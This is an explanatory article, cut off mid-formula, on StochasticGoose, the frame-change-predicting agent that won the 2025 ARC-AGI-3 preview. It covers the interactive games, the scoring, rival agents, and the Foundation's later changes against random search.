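# StochasticGoose: the agent that won the 2025 ARC-AGI-3 Preview competition

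## The competition and its games

StochasticGoose is a computer program that plays small puzzle games without instructions. Dries Smit wrote it in the summer of 2025 at Tufa Labs, an independent research group in Zurich, with Jack Cole as adviser and reviewer. That August it won the preview competition for ARC-AGI-3, a test of how efficiently an AI system learns unfamiliar games. It scored 12.58%, where 100% means learning the games as efficiently as people do.

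Smit's field is reinforcement learning, in which programs improve by trial and error. He told Machine Learning Street Talk's *The Benchmark With No Instructions* (2026) that he joined late and had two weeks to build the agent. (MLST discloses that Tufa Labs sponsors the podcast, though Smit is blunt there about the agent's limits.) Tufa Labs was about a year old. In a hiring notice carried by HNHiring (2025), its founder described starting the lab after a career in quantitative finance and choosing ARC, the family of tests that includes ARC-AGI-3, as its first subject. Cole also worked on the older ARC puzzles. His team, MindsAI, placed third in the main 2025 contest, which ended in November, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026).

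### Why games

ARC, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, is a set of puzzles that the AI researcher François Chollet published in 2019. Each puzzle typically shows three pairs of coloured grids, with at most 30 cells on a side and ten colours. The solver has to work out the rule that turns each pair's input grid into its output grid, then draw the output for a new input, with two tries to get it right. Every puzzle has its own rule, so remembering old answers doesn't help. Chollet meant the puzzles to measure artificial general intelligence (the "AGI" in the later name), which he defines by how efficiently a system picks up skills it wasn't trained for. The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that Chollet founded with Mike Knoop, runs contests on the puzzles.

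A static puzzle gives the solver all the information at the start, and the task is always to fill in the output grid. The solver never has to decide where to look, remember what happened twenty moves ago, or work out what would count as winning. The Foundation argues for games because static puzzles leave these things out. In its recap of the contest, ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview* (2025), it named four abilities that interactive tests can reach. One is learning on the fly, which means recombining what one already knows to make sense of something new, and static puzzles tested that as well. The others are exploration (getting information through one's own choices), memory (choosing what to keep from earlier experience) and what the Foundation calls goal acquisition (setting intermediate goals while the final one is still unknown).

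The ARC Prize Foundation designed its own games because it considered existing video games unsuitable. On the preview's web page, ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3*, it faulted the earlier wave of research on Atari games because the programs could not get beyond memorised pixels, the measurements ignored efficiency, and there was no properly hidden test set. In a talk, AI Engineer's *Measuring AGI* (2025), the Foundation's president, Greg Kamradt, questioned how much finishing Pokémon proves about a language model, since the game is already familiar. The Foundation wanted games that a person could pick up in under a minute and finish in five to ten minutes, without instructions. The games could not use language, trivia or cultural symbols, and could assume only "core knowledge", the basic grasp of objects, shapes and space that children acquire very early.

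The ARC Prize Foundation gave a further argument for moving away from static puzzles only after the preview, in its technical report *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). It argued that AI developers can now generate huge numbers of similar puzzles and train on them, deliberately or not. As evidence, it cited a reasoning trace in which Google's Gemini 3 used ARC's numbering of colours, 3 for green and 6 for magenta, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the numbering. This is good evidence that the model's training included ARC data, but weaker evidence that this exposure produced its scores.

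### One turn of play

All the preview games were turn-based. The agent (the program that plays) receives a *frame*, a picture of 64 by 64 cells in 16 possible colours. ARC Prize's *Game Schema* specifies that each frame is a grid of numbers from 0 to 15, with positions counted from the top left corner. The agent sends back one *action*, and the game returns the next frame, or a short run of frames if something slides across the screen. Nothing moves while the agent is deciding, so reacting quickly gives no advantage.

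ARC Prize's *Actions* lists four keys that usually mean up, down, left and right, a fifth key whose use varies from game to game, and a click on one cell, for which the agent supplies two coordinates between 0 and 63. There is also a reset. An undo action was added after the preview because players asked for it. No single game needs all of these. If a game accepts clicks, the interface shows only that clicking is possible, not which of the 4,096 cells will respond. During the preview, many developers were unsure even which kinds of action a game accepted, and the Foundation promised to make that clearer.

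The games have no stated goal and no running score. Rudakov, Shock and Cowley (2025) point out in *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* that the only feedback is the completion of a level. An ordinary arcade game awards points for each small success, which a learning program can use to improve, but here an agent one move short of the solution gets no more feedback than one that has only clicked on the background. When the agent meets the unknown winning condition, the next level appears. An unlabeled bar in the frame shows how many steps remain, and when they run out, the level restarts.

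Each game consists of eight to ten levels that the player must complete in order. Every level keeps what came before and adds something new, so understanding the early levels helps a person with the later ones. A program finds this much harder to exploit, because the levels share the idea of the game and not the arrangement of the cells. The preview games do help a program by containing no chance, so the same action in the same situation always has the same result.

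### The games themselves

The Foundation released three public games, code-named ls20, ft09 and vc33, which developers could play and test on as much as they liked. It held back three private games for scoring.

The game ls20 is a maze seen from above. The player moves an object around it with the arrow keys and has to reach an exit door, which opens only for the right key. The key is a symbol on the screen, and at the start it has the wrong shape. Another object in the maze changes the key when the player moves onto it. To solve the first level, the player must visit that object until the key matches the door, then reach the door before the steps run out. According to Rudakov and colleagues, level 2 adds pellets that refill the supply of steps, level 3 gives the key a colour that must also match, and by level 8 the player can see only part of the map.

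None of this is written on the screen. Sawtell-Rickson (2025), in *ARC-AGI 3 2025 July Demo*, showed ChatGPT a frame from ls20 and asked for a description. ChatGPT guessed that a row of purple dots at the top was a progress bar, a health bar or perhaps decoration, which was a decent guess, since the dots show the steps remaining. It wrongly took three red squares in the corner for the buttons that close and minimise a window, and it misidentified the object that the player controls. A person might well make similar guesses at first, and would then press a key and see what moved.

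In ft09 the player clicks on a grid of tiles to make it fit a pattern. Smaller patterned tiles scattered across the grid serve as clues. *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026) explains that each clue shows which surrounding tiles must match a reference colour and which must differ from it, a little like the numbers in Minesweeper. The clues can overlap, so changing a tile to satisfy one may break another, and a careless solver can keep alternating between them. The player changes the grid directly in the early levels, but later levels require what Sawtell-Rickson calls tools.

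The third public game, vc33, has containers partly full of white tiles. Clicking a switch moves tiles from one container to another, lowering the height of the tiles in the first and raising it in the second. The player must line up a coloured block with a mark of the same colour on the wall by adjusting these heights and sometimes moving the block between places. The first level takes fewer than five actions and level 6 takes about 50, according to the Foundation's later figures.

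Sawtell-Rickson also tried writing solvers by hand for ls20 and ft09, with a language model filling in the code. About 80% of the resulting code only interpreted the picture, for example by identifying a patch as a wall or a set of dots as a counter. Once the program had identified the objects, planning was comparatively easy. This is one person's experience with partial solutions, but it fits the Foundation's claim that the games are easy for people, who interpret the picture without noticing.

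The private games were sp80, lp85 and as66. Rudakov, whose own agent finished third, and his colleagues give the controls for all six games:

| Game | Set | Controls | Possible actions each turn | Levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ls20 | Public | Arrow keys | 4 | 8 |
| ft09 | Public | Clicks | 4,096 | 10 |
| vc33 | Public | Clicks | 4,096 | 9 |
| sp80 | Private | Arrow keys and clicks | 4,100 | 8 |
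| lp85 | Private | Clicks | 4,096 | 8 |
| as66 | Private | Arrow keys and clicks | 4,100 | 9 |

The number of possible actions jumps from 4 with arrow keys to 4,096 with clicks because each of the 64 × 64 cells counts as a separate action. The gap widens with every further move, so there are 16 possible sequences of two arrow presses but almost 17 million of two clicks. A person has far fewer options to consider because they see a handful of shapes and click on one. A program that starts with no concept of a shape has 4,096 equally plausible places to click. All three private games accepted clicks. Two of them also mixed clicks with arrow keys, which none of the public games did, so an agent built too closely around the public games could fail because of the controls alone.

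### The terms of the contest

The contest opened on 18 July 2025 and submissions closed on 10 August. Developers had a little over three weeks, although the Foundation calls it a 30-day competition. The Foundation announced the winners on 19 August. The original rules, in ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview Agent Competition* (2025), set a first prize of $5,000, a second prize of $2,500 and further awards of $500 at the organisers' discretion. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code, sponsored the contest. Anyone who wanted a prize had to publish their code under an open licence.

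The organisers ran the contest informally and reserved the right to change almost anything about it. Before committing to the design of the full benchmark, which came out in March 2026, they wanted to stress-test the games, hear complaints about the software, and see what kinds of agent people would build. On the podcast, Smit described the contest's purpose more specifically, as a check for obvious solutions that would get around what the Foundation was trying to test.

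The Foundation received twelve entries and ran eight of them on the private games. It chose the eight partly by their results on the three public games and partly by judgement, because it did not want to reward an agent fitted to those three games. Smit said that overfitting was "super easy" on the public leaderboard, and recalled that StochasticGoose was nowhere near the top of it.

Agents that did their own computing had eight hours on a single RTX 5090, a high-end consumer graphics card. Agents that called a commercial language model had the same time limit and had to cost less than $1,000 to run. According to Rudakov and colleagues, the organisers allowed at most ten actions a second, which is 288,000 actions over eight hours, or up to 96,000 for each of the three private games. Only agents that chose each move within a tenth of a second could use the full allowance, so those that stopped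 to reason about each move could take far fewer actions.

Rank depended on the number of levels completed in the private games, with fewer actions as the tiebreaker. The percentage score, which compares an agent's actions with a person's, did not decide the order. ARC Prize's results table makes this visible: Fluxonian, an entry built on a language model, had a score of 8.04% but only five levels, and it stands below the runner-up, which had 6.71% and 13 levels. (The tiebreaker is harder to find in the table. Two entries completed five levels each, and the one that used more actions comes first.)

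An agent could therefore use far more actions than necessary and still win. Level 6 of vc33 takes about 50 actions, but an agent that took 50,000 on a similar level would not drop in the ranking unless another agent tied with it.

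## How the agent chose its actions

Because an agent is allowed so many actions, it could make some progress by pressing keys at random. The ARC Prize Foundation calculated in *ARC-AGI-3* that random play has a 1 in 355 chance of completing the first level of ls20, which uses only the four arrow keys. Random clicking is far less promising, because clicking most of the 4,096 cells does nothing. StochasticGoose also chooses its actions at random, but it predicts how likely each one is to change the frame and picks the likelier ones more often, so it avoids most of the useless actions.

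Smit told Machine Learning Street Talk that he arrived at this approach after other ideas had failed. Only three games were public, and training on them in advance would have fitted the agent to those three, so it had to learn while it played. Ordinary reinforcement learning needs a reward, and the only real one here was completing a level. The agent never returns to a level it has completed, so learning a better route through it would have been pointless.

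He then tried curiosity-driven exploration, an older method that gives the agent a bonus, in place of missing rewards, for reaching things it can't yet predict. He wanted to train a model to predict the next frame from the current frame and the action, and to send the agent wherever the model predicted badly. The approach looked promising, but he couldn't get it working in his two weeks, so he fell back on the cruder assumption that any change in the frame is interesting.

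That made the learning problem much smaller, because StochasticGoose only has to predict whether an action will change the frame, rather than the colour of each of the 4,096 cells in the next frame. The drawback is that the agent keeps pressing a switch that turns a light on and off, since every press changes the frame and the prediction stays high. In the version of curiosity that Rudakov and colleagues trace to a 2017 paper by Pathak and others, the bonus is the prediction error, which shrinks as the model improves, so the same switch would earn a bonus for the first few presses and then almost nothing.

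### From the frame to a prediction

Tufa Labs' *ARC-AGI Challenge 3*, the description that accompanies the agent's public code, explains its design. The agent first splits each frame into 16 channels, one for each colour. Each channel is a 64 by 64 grid with a 1 wherever that colour appears and a 0 everywhere else. The colour numbers are only labels, and feeding them in directly would suggest that colour 8 is twice colour 4, or that colours 7 and 8 are similar.

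The channels go into a convolutional network, which slides small filters across the picture and records how strongly each patch matches each filter. StochasticGoose has four convolutional layers, with 32, 64, 128 and 256 filters. The first layer takes the colours as input and each later layer takes the output of the one before, so the later filters can respond to larger and more complicated patterns, such as a bordered square or the end of a bar.

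Two outputs share these four layers. One gives a prediction for each of the five keys, and the other for clicking each of the 4,096 cells, laid out as a 64 by 64 grid that lines up with the frame.

The click output is convolutional too, and this matters because each move supplies so little information. A click on one cell shows whether that cell responds and leaves the other 4,095 untested. A more conventional design would flatten the picture into one long list of numbers and connect the whole list to every output. Each cell would then have its own weights and would need its own evidence. With shared filters, a successful click on a blue square in one corner also raises the prediction for an identical blue square in the opposite corner. (Identical squares don't always behave identically, and then the sharing misleads.)

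Flattening would also take about 4.3 billion weights if the last layer keeps its 256 channels at the full 64 by 64 resolution, because each of that layer's roughly one million numbers would connect to all 4,096 outputs. A network that large would be poorly suited to running on one graphics card at a tenth of a second per move.

### Learning from each move

After each action the agent compares the new frame with the old one. Write s for the old frame, a for the action and s′ for the new frame. The label y is then

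y = 1 if s′ ≠ s, and y = 0 if s′ = s.

The network's prediction p is a number between 0 and 1, which it produces by passing its raw output through a sigmoid, a function that squeezes any number into that range. Training adjusts the network to reduce the loss

L = −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)] − λH.

The part in square brackets is binary cross-entropy, the standard loss for yes-or-no predictions. It penalizes confident mistakes heavily. If an action changes the frame, a prediction of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1, while 0.01 gives a loss of about 4.6. H is entropy, which measures how uncertain the predictions are, and λ is a small weight. Subtracting λH slightly favors less certain predictions, so a few early failures are less likely to rule out an action permanently.

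Smit said on the podcast that the on-screen step counter in the preview games, a shrinking bar, didn't move when an action did nothing in the game. The agent could therefore treat any movement of the bar as a sign that the game had accepted the action, even if the action had no other visible effect. If the bar had shrunk after every action, every action would have changed the frame and every label would have been 1. The rule therefore depended on how the counter worked in the preview games, which the Foundation later changed.

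The agent stores its experience in a replay buffer, a collection of past examples on which the network trains repeatedly. The buffer holds up to 200,000 frame-action pairs, each with its label. The contest limited the agent to 96,000 actions per private game, so the buffer had room for everything the agent did in a game.

Before adding a pair to the buffer, the agent computes a hash, a short fingerprint of the data, and skips the pair if the buffer already contains that fingerprint. The games contain no chance, so repeating an action in the same frame normally gives no new information. Without the check, the buffer could fill up with copies of a few failures, because a click on the background leaves the frame unchanged and the agent may well click the same spot again. The check is less effective for actions that work, because the bar gets shorter each time. Turning a switch on and then off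 restores the layout but not the bar, so the frame counts as new unless something hides the bar first.

Smit described most of this as basic engineering with the sole aim of speed, since the agent had to start making useful moves within its first thousand or so actions. He also mentioned prioritised replay, in which the network trains more often on some stored examples, usually the ones it predicts worst.

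In a replay of vc33 that ARC Prize published, the agent makes nearly 350 clicks without any result, then begins to find the cells that respond and concentrates on them. If those first clicks were close to random, the responsive area must have been tiny. With 41 responsive cells out of 4,096, 350 misses in a row would happen only about 3% of the time, so a dozen responsive cells is a better guess. The failures may have helped a little, since each miss on the background lowers the prediction for other cells that look like background. But a network trained only on failures will tend to lower its predictions everywhere, and it needs a first success before it can tell which cells respond.

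When the agent reaches a new level, it empties the buffer and resets the network so that it doesn't carry over confident predictions that no longer hold. A colour that marked a switch on one level might be decoration on the next, and the old frames won't come back anyway. The drawback is that the agent has to relearn on every level what it can click, even when the switches look exactly the same.

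This is reinforcement learning only in a loose sense, though both Tufa Labs and ARC Prize call it "a simple reinforcement learning approach". In reinforcement learning, the value of an action normally includes the rewards it makes possible later. StochasticGoose's network is a classifier that predicts only whether an action will change the frame, and Tufa Labs itself lists the training under supervised learning. Completing a level is not part of the loss and affects the network only by causing it to be erased. One could still call the method reinforcement learning by counting each frame change as a reward of 1 and ignoring everything that happens afterwards, but that leaves out the part of reinforcement learning that deals with consequences. The agent does resemble a reinforcement learner in that its own actions produce the examples it trains on.

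### From predictions to moves

The agent picks its actions at random, with better odds for those it predicts are more likely to change the frame. If it always took the action with the highest prediction, it might find one working switch and press it until time ran out, since every press would change the frame and confirm the prediction.

The agent draws each action in two stages. It first picks one of the keys or a click, and if it picks a click, it then picks the cell. Without the first stage, clicks would far outnumber key presses in the private games that use both. An agent that drew evenly from a single list of 4,100 actions would press an arrow key about once in a thousand moves.

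An invented example shows how much the second stage can improve on random clicking. Suppose that 41 of the 4,096 cells are live, meaning that they respond to a click. A random click has about a 1% chance of hitting one. Suppose also that the trained network gives each live cell a value of 0.9 and each dead cell 0.01, and that the agent picks cells in proportion to these values, the simplest way to turn 4,096 separate predictions into one choice. The live cells total 41 × 0.9 = 36.9 and the dead cells total 4,055 × 0.01 = 40.55, so the chance of hitting a live cell is 36.9 / 77.45, or about 48%.

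So the agent hits a live cell almost half the time, up from once in 100. Each live cell is 90 times as likely to be picked as each dead one, but there are 99 times as many dead cells, so the agent still misses slightly more often than it hits. Raising the live cells' scores from 0.9 to 1 would improve the hit rate only to 50%, while lowering the dead cells' scores from 0.01 to 0.001 would bring it to 90%. Most of the benefit therefore comes from giving dead cells very low scores, which too strong an entropy term would hinder.

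(The result also depends on the assumption about proportions. A softmax, another common way of turning a network's raw outputs into a choice, exaggerates the differences between them and would give 90% straight away.)

MLST's episode notes describe the method as brute force that searched only the actions that changed the frame. "Only" is a little strong if misses remain this common, but a miss did little harm in the preview because it used up just one action and left the game, including its step counter, unchanged.

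### Where the method breaks

The same example can be extended to a whole level. If the 41 live cells form four buttons of about equal size, the solution is one particular sequence of five presses, and the level restarts after every five, there are 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 1,024 possible sequences. Pressing the buttons at random therefore takes 1,024 attempts on average, or 5,120 presses. An agent that clicks anywhere on the screen needs about 512,000 clicks to do this, far more than the contest allowed. With the filter's 48% hit rate, it needs fewer than 11,000, well within the limit.

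But if the solution takes ten presses, the filtered agent needs about 22 million clicks. The filter reduces the number of clicks needed for each press but does not affect the order of the presses. Real games are usually easier, since many sequences may solve a level and some mistakes can be undone, but the difficulty still grows very quickly with the length of the solution.

The agent can't do better because nothing in it represents a goal. In ls20, the move that carries the player through the exit door gets the same label as a step back down the corridor, so the network can't learn to rank a promising change above a pointless one. The agent also looks only one move ahead, so it can't plan a detour to change the key before heading for the door. A language model that recognises a maze can draw on what it learned about mazes in training, but the Tufa Labs team pointed out on the podcast that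 StochasticGoose has no concept of a maze encoded in it.

The agent also doesn't keep a map. The buffer stores many of the frames it has been through, but only to train the network. The agent doesn't check the buffer to see whether it has been in a situation before or which actions it hasn't tried there. It can therefore go round in circles indefinitely, and it treats a dead end much the same no matter how many times it has been there.

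These gaps matter most in games with arrow keys. There are only four actions, and most of them change the frame, so there is little to filter out. The network can learn to avoid walking into walls, which saves some moves. But in an open area all four directions get high predictions, so the agent wanders at random. Along a straight corridor, 100 random steps typically leave the player only about 10 squares from where it started, and 400 steps about 20. In ls20 the player may run out of steps long before that.

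### Two agents that kept a map

The contest's runner-up, Will Dick's Blind Squirrel, does record where it has been. According to ARC Prize, it builds a graph whose points are distinct frames and whose links are actions. It discards actions that lead nowhere or only loop back. When it completes a level, it labels the recorded states with their distance from the solution and uses these labels to retrain a value model, a small image network based on ResNet18. The model ranks actions by how much they seem to bring the next milestone closer. Blind Squirrel therefore learns from its successes and can apply what it learned on one level to the next, while StochasticGoose discards what it could learn from success.

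Rudakov and colleagues built their agent without any training. It divides each frame into connected patches of a single colour and treats each patch as one thing to click, which reduces thousands of possible clicks to the number of patches. It sorts the patches into five ranks by size, shape and colour, with likely buttons first and anything resembling a status bar last. Within a rank, a small button has the same chance of being clicked as a large one, whereas StochasticGoose picks individual cells, so a button with twice the area gets about twice the clicks. Rudakov and colleagues' agent also hides the status bar before comparing frames, so that two positions that differ only in the number of steps left count as the same.

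If the current position has an untried action of high enough rank, the agent tries it, choosing at random if there are several. Otherwise, it takes the shortest route in its graph to the nearest position that has one. Once it has tried all the high-ranked actions it can reach, it moves on to the next rank. Dividing the screen into patches seems to account for much of the gain in the clicking games. A random agent with only that step added completed five levels of vc33 within 4,000 actions.

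The authors based the ranking rules on their own idea of what a button looks like, while StochasticGoose learns what responds from the game itself. The graph also grows with every new position, and the authors found it impractical from level 3 of ls20 and level 6 of ft09, where there are too many positions to explore. It also relies on the frame showing everything that matters. Because of a small bookkeeping error, the version they entered in the contest didn't mark actions that restarted the level as tried, so it could keep returning to the same action and restarting the level. StochasticGoose can't get stuck in quite that way, because it draws its moves at random and doesn't head for untried actions.

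Rudakov and his colleagues note that Smit's agent had no structured exploration. They suggest combining the two approaches, with a graph to guide the search and a trained network to help choose the actions. Blind Squirrel already combined them in a similar way, but its network had nothing to learn from until the agent had completed a level by exploring.

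## What it scored against humans and other agents

StochasticGoose completed 18 of the 25 levels (72%) in the three private games, using 255,964 actions. It finished two of the games, which account for 16 or 17 of those levels, and completed only one or two levels of the third. Its official score was 12.58%, much lower than 72%, because the score depends on how many actions each level took.

### How the score works

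ARC Prize based its method on work from the lab of the cognitive scientist Josh Tenenbaum. For each level the agent completes, write h for the number of actions in the human baseline and a for the number the agent used. Then

level score = h / a.

An agent that takes 200 actions on a level where people take 20 scores 10% for that level, and a level it doesn't complete scores zero. The score for a game is the average over all its levels, and the total is the average over the three games. Actions count whether the agent is finding out how the game works or carrying out a plan. People have to explore too, so the human action count includes their false starts.

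In as66, which has nine levels, playing one level as efficiently as a person adds 3.70 percentage points to the total score (1/9 × 1/3). In the other two games, which have eight levels each, it adds 4.17 points (1/8 × 1/3). An agent could therefore match StochasticGoose's 12.58% by playing about three levels as well as a person and failing the other 22.

StochasticGoose averaged about 17% or 18% on the 18 levels it completed, but it can't have scored that evenly. It used an average of about 14,200 actions per completed level, and at that rate it would score only 0.35% on a level that takes a person 50 actions. Its score must have come from the levels it completed quickly, with almost nothing added by the levels that took most of the actions.

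The replay of vc33, a public game that didn't count towards the competition score, shows how much a slow start can lower a score. The first level takes fewer than five actions, so after nearly 350 wasted clicks the agent would have scored less than 1.5% even if it had then solved the level immediately. Rudakov and colleagues' graph search typically completed the same level in nine actions.

### What 100% stands for

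ARC Prize calculated the contest scores from what it called preliminary results of human testing. The human data it published came from the preview website, where over 1,200 people played more than 3,900 games in the first month. Most of them beat the games, but people who choose to play puzzle games are probably better at them than the general public. ARC Prize counted only each player's first run, but some players may have practised anonymously before logging in. Both problems would make people look more efficient and the agents less efficient.

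ARC Prize decided not to use these data for standardised scoring, and planned a controlled study of more than 200 people for the full benchmark. The website also offered only the three public games at the time, but the contest scores required human figures for the private games. ARC Prize didn't state in its recap how many people had tested the private games.

A score of 100% therefore represents a provisional estimate of how people play a game for the first time. Persistent players who repeated a game got their action counts down to the theoretical minimum. Not everyone finishes a game, however. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes a later controlled test in which ten people played a seven-level version of vc33. Six completed every level, and the other four completed six, three, two and none.

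StochasticGoose's 12.58% score isn't directly comparable with results from the older ARC puzzles. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues, 2026) lists the best AI results as 90.5% on the first version, 54.2% on the second and 12.58% on the third, with humans at 100% on each. The first two figures are shares of puzzles solved, while the third measures efficiency, so part of the apparent drop comes from the change in metric. The 72% of levels completed isn't comparable either, because the older puzzles allow two tries and StochasticGoose had tens of thousands.

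### The other entries

ARC Prize's results table lists seven entries. The last column here divides each agent's actions by its completed levels:

| Entry | Type | Score | Levels completed | Actions | Actions per completed level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StochasticGoose | Smart random (convolutional network) | 12.58% | 18 | 255,964 | 14,220 |
| Blind Squirrel | Smart random (rules) | 6.71% | 13 | 109,108 | 8,393 |
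| Explore It Till You Solve It | Smart random (frame graph) | 3.64% | 12 | 278,158 | 23,180 |
| GuidedRandomAgent | Smart random (rules) | 2.24% | 11 | 39,881 | 3,626 |
| Fluxonian | Language model writing code | 8.04% | 5 | 11,890 | 2,378 |
| Play Zero Agent | Random play and language models | 4.37% | 5 | 7,226 | 1,445 |
| Tomas Engine | Language model | 3.70% | 1 | 79 | 79 |

ARC Prize calls the four entries that completed the most levels "smart random." Explore It Till You Solve It is Rudakov's graph search.

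The figures in the last column are rough because they include actions spent on levels the agent never finished. StochasticGoose may have used its full allowance of 96,000 actions on the game it couldn't finish. If so, it needed between 9,400 and 10,000 actions per level in the other two games.

Fluxonian completed five levels to Blind Squirrel's 13 but scored higher because it completed its levels with far fewer actions. Its score averages about 40% per completed level, compared with about 13% for Blind Squirrel.

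Tomas Engine crashed often and completed only one level, yet it scored slightly higher than Rudakov's agent, which completed 12. Its score of 3.70% is exactly what an agent gets for completing one level of as66 as efficiently as a person. That could have been luck, since the first level of as66 is short enough that one run of the graph search completed it in 13 actions. The test had so few levels that completing one quickly by luck could add more to a score than completing a dozen slowly.

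### Learning or a large budget?

It is harder to tell how many of the 18 levels StochasticGoose completed because of its network and how many because it had a quarter of a million tries.

Rudakov and colleagues later compared several agents on all six games, limiting each to 4,000 actions per game, about as many as Fluxonian had used. They ran their own agents five times each and took the median, but used Fluxonian's single official result because running it again would have been expensive. A random agent completed six private levels and Fluxonian completed five. With only one Fluxonian run and a gap of one level, this doesn't show that the language model was worse than chance, but it gives no sign that it was better.

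The random agent completed six levels, a third of StochasticGoose's total, with no learning and less than a twentieth of the actions. GuidedRandomAgent, which added hand-written rules to random play, completed 11 levels in the contest with less than a sixth of StochasticGoose's actions.

A larger budget also helps a good deal by itself. Within the 4,000-action limit, the graph search completed ten private levels. In full eight-hour runs it completed a median of 16, so the same method gained six levels just from having more time. (In the official test it had completed only 12, because of the bug that kept restarting levels.)

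The gains varied from game to game. In as66, the graph search completed all nine levels in every run, and its median action counts per level add up to about 8,900. In sp80, it typically needed 36,000 actions for the second level alone, and no run got past the third.

Rudakov and colleagues' runs also varied. Their success rates for each level imply that one of the five full runs completed at least 19 private levels and another at least 18, so an agent with no training matched or beat StochasticGoose's total in two runs out of five. The comparison is a little generous to the graph search, because they had fixed the bug by then. StochasticGoose also had only one official run, which may have been lucky or unlucky. Still, the results show that an agent could complete 18 levels without learning anything, provided it kept track of where it had been.

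Neither Rudakov and colleagues nor ARC Prize reported a run of the random agent with the full budget of 96,000 actions per game. Rudakov and colleagues plotted the simpler agents only up to 10,000 actions. The 12-level gap between the random agent and StochasticGoose therefore reflects both StochasticGoose's network and its action budget, which was 24 times as large.

A random agent with the full allowance would probably have completed more than six levels, but 18 seems unlikely. In lp85, which accepts only clicks, the random agent completed no levels in 4,000 actions, and it could complete one only after the screen was divided into shapes. StochasticGoose completed at least one level of lp85 and probably all eight, since the graph search did worst in sp80. Learning which cells respond would have helped most in lp85. The network probably mattered less in as66, because even a random agent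 made progress there.

ARC Prize concluded from the contest that some of the preview games were "too friendly to random search". Its later technical report, *ARC-AGI-3*, described both StochasticGoose and Blind Squirrel as informed search that tried as many actions as possible in the hope of finding a winning combination by chance. Rudakov and colleagues' results support that description.

### Language models in 2025

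In the launch demonstrations, OpenAI's o3 and xAI's Grok 4, two of the leading models of the time, completed no level. But according to The Decoder's *New ARC-AGI-3 benchmark shows that humans still outperform LLMs*, the OpenAI researcher Zhiqing Sun said that the company's new ChatGPT agent could solve the first game. An entry of unknown origin was leading the public leaderboard, but The Decoder couldn't establish whether it was OpenAI's. Sun's claim concerned a public game, and success there was weak evidence of how an agent would do on the private ones.

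The language-model entries in the contest did slightly better, but ARC Prize's limits on time and cost handicapped them. Fluxonian, which used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to write Python code for playing the games, made only about 4,000 of the 96,000 moves allowed per game, or one move every 2.4 seconds if it played for the full eight hours. To make as many moves as StochasticGoose, it would have had to choose each one in about a ninth of a second and spend less than 0.4 cents of its $1,000 budget on it.

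The handicap explains much of the gap between 18 levels and five, but not why Fluxonian did no better than a random agent with the same number of moves. For a player who understood the game, 4,000 moves was plenty. ARC Prize's charts of people playing the public games stop at 600 actions for a whole game, although some players needed more. Fluxonian had several times as many moves as a typical person needed and finished no game.

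The developer of Play Zero Agent ran into problems with both speed and understanding. Abhiraj explains in *ARC AGI 3 Preview Competition* that the agent began by playing randomly and gave a video of this to Google's Gemini, which proposed ten hypotheses about the game. The agent then chose a goal and asked Gemini for moves towards it. Google limited how often the agent could call Gemini, which caused errors. When a call failed, the agent made a random move instead, so chance may have helped it complete some of its five levels.

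But Abhiraj also found that the hypotheses and goals were weak, and that most of the models had trouble identifying changes between two frames. When Abhiraj supplied the goal and some hints by hand, the part of the agent that chose the moves worked as expected. The main difficulty was working out the game's goal, and faster calls would not have fixed that.

Cost may still have mattered indirectly, by pushing developers towards cheaper models. Abhiraj mostly used Gemini 2.5 Flash, the smaller, faster version, but found that the more expensive Pro version did better at some steps. The contest therefore tested inexpensive models inside software that people had written in a few weeks. The failures of o3 and Grok 4 suggest that stronger models wouldn't have done much better at the time, but that soon changed. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in 2026 this model used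 fewer actions than the median tested human on 96% of levels.

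## Why the method failed on the harder games, and what worked later

ARC Prize concluded from the preview that random search could beat some of its games, and it promised to make later games more resistant to it. It also planned to cut off agents stuck in loops, which had produced replays of tens of gigabytes. By the time the full benchmark came out in March 2026, ARC Prize had changed both the games and the scoring in ways that put StochasticGoose at a disadvantage.

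### Closing off random search

The Foundation now has a program play every new game at random before accepting it. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, each run lasts up to 1,000,000 steps, and random play must not beat any level after the first. The first level is a tutorial, so an occasional lucky win there is acceptable.

A second program maps the positions a level can reach, much as Rudakov and colleagues' agent did while playing, and estimates how often random play would win. The limit is one win in 10,000 attempts, and the first level of ls20 is far over it, at one in 355. If an attempt lasts 50 actions, random play needs about 18,000 actions on average to beat that level, well within the 96,000 that StochasticGoose had for each private game. A level at the limit would take an average of 500,000 actions.

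These tests use plain random play, though, and StochasticGoose did better than that by learning which actions to avoid. A level could pass them and still be beaten by an agent with a good filter. A change to the step counter broke StochasticGoose's filter. Smit told Machine Learning Street Talk that the counter's bar in the new games moves even when an action does nothing else, so the network learns to predict a change everywhere. The check for duplicates also stops working, since the bar makes each frame look new.

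A developer could fix this by hiding the bar before comparing frames. But a miss now also uses up one of the level's limited steps, which it didn't in the preview. In the invented level from earlier, which has four buttons and takes five presses to solve, the filtered agent needed fewer than 11,000 clicks when only real presses counted towards the five. If misses count as well, each click has about a 12% chance of hitting the right button, so five correct clicks in a row come up about once in 40,000 attempts, or 200,000 clicks. Smit said brute force might still get through a first level, but the second would take an enormous amount of computing.

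The Foundation also made the held-back games unlike the public ones. There are 25 public games, 55 "semi-private" games for testing commercial models, and 55 fully private games for the contest. The designers checked whether any two games could be solved by one program at most half as long as two separate solutions combined. If they could, the games were probably too similar.

That rule mainly hurts agents built around the public games, and StochasticGoose carried nothing over from them. The difficulty of the new games explains its collapse better than the fact that they were unseen. Their later levels combine what the player learned on earlier ones, but StochasticGoose erases its network at the start of every level. In its episode notes, MLST partly blames the collapse on "unseen games", but the three games on which StochasticGoose won the preview were also unseen.

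### A harsher score

The new score is called Relative Human Action Efficiency, or RHAE. As in the preview, it divides the human number of actions, h, by the agent's number, a, but it then squares the result:

level score = min(1.15, h / a)²

The limit of 1.15 keeps an agent that finds a freak shortcut from earning a huge score on one level. For h, the Foundation ranks the people who completed the level on their first run and takes the one in the middle, or just below it if the number is even. (The Tufa Labs team recalled that h was originally the second-best human result on each level, which made 100% almost impossible even for the best human player.)

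Later levels also count for more. In a game with n levels, where S₁ is the score for the first level and an unfinished level scores zero,

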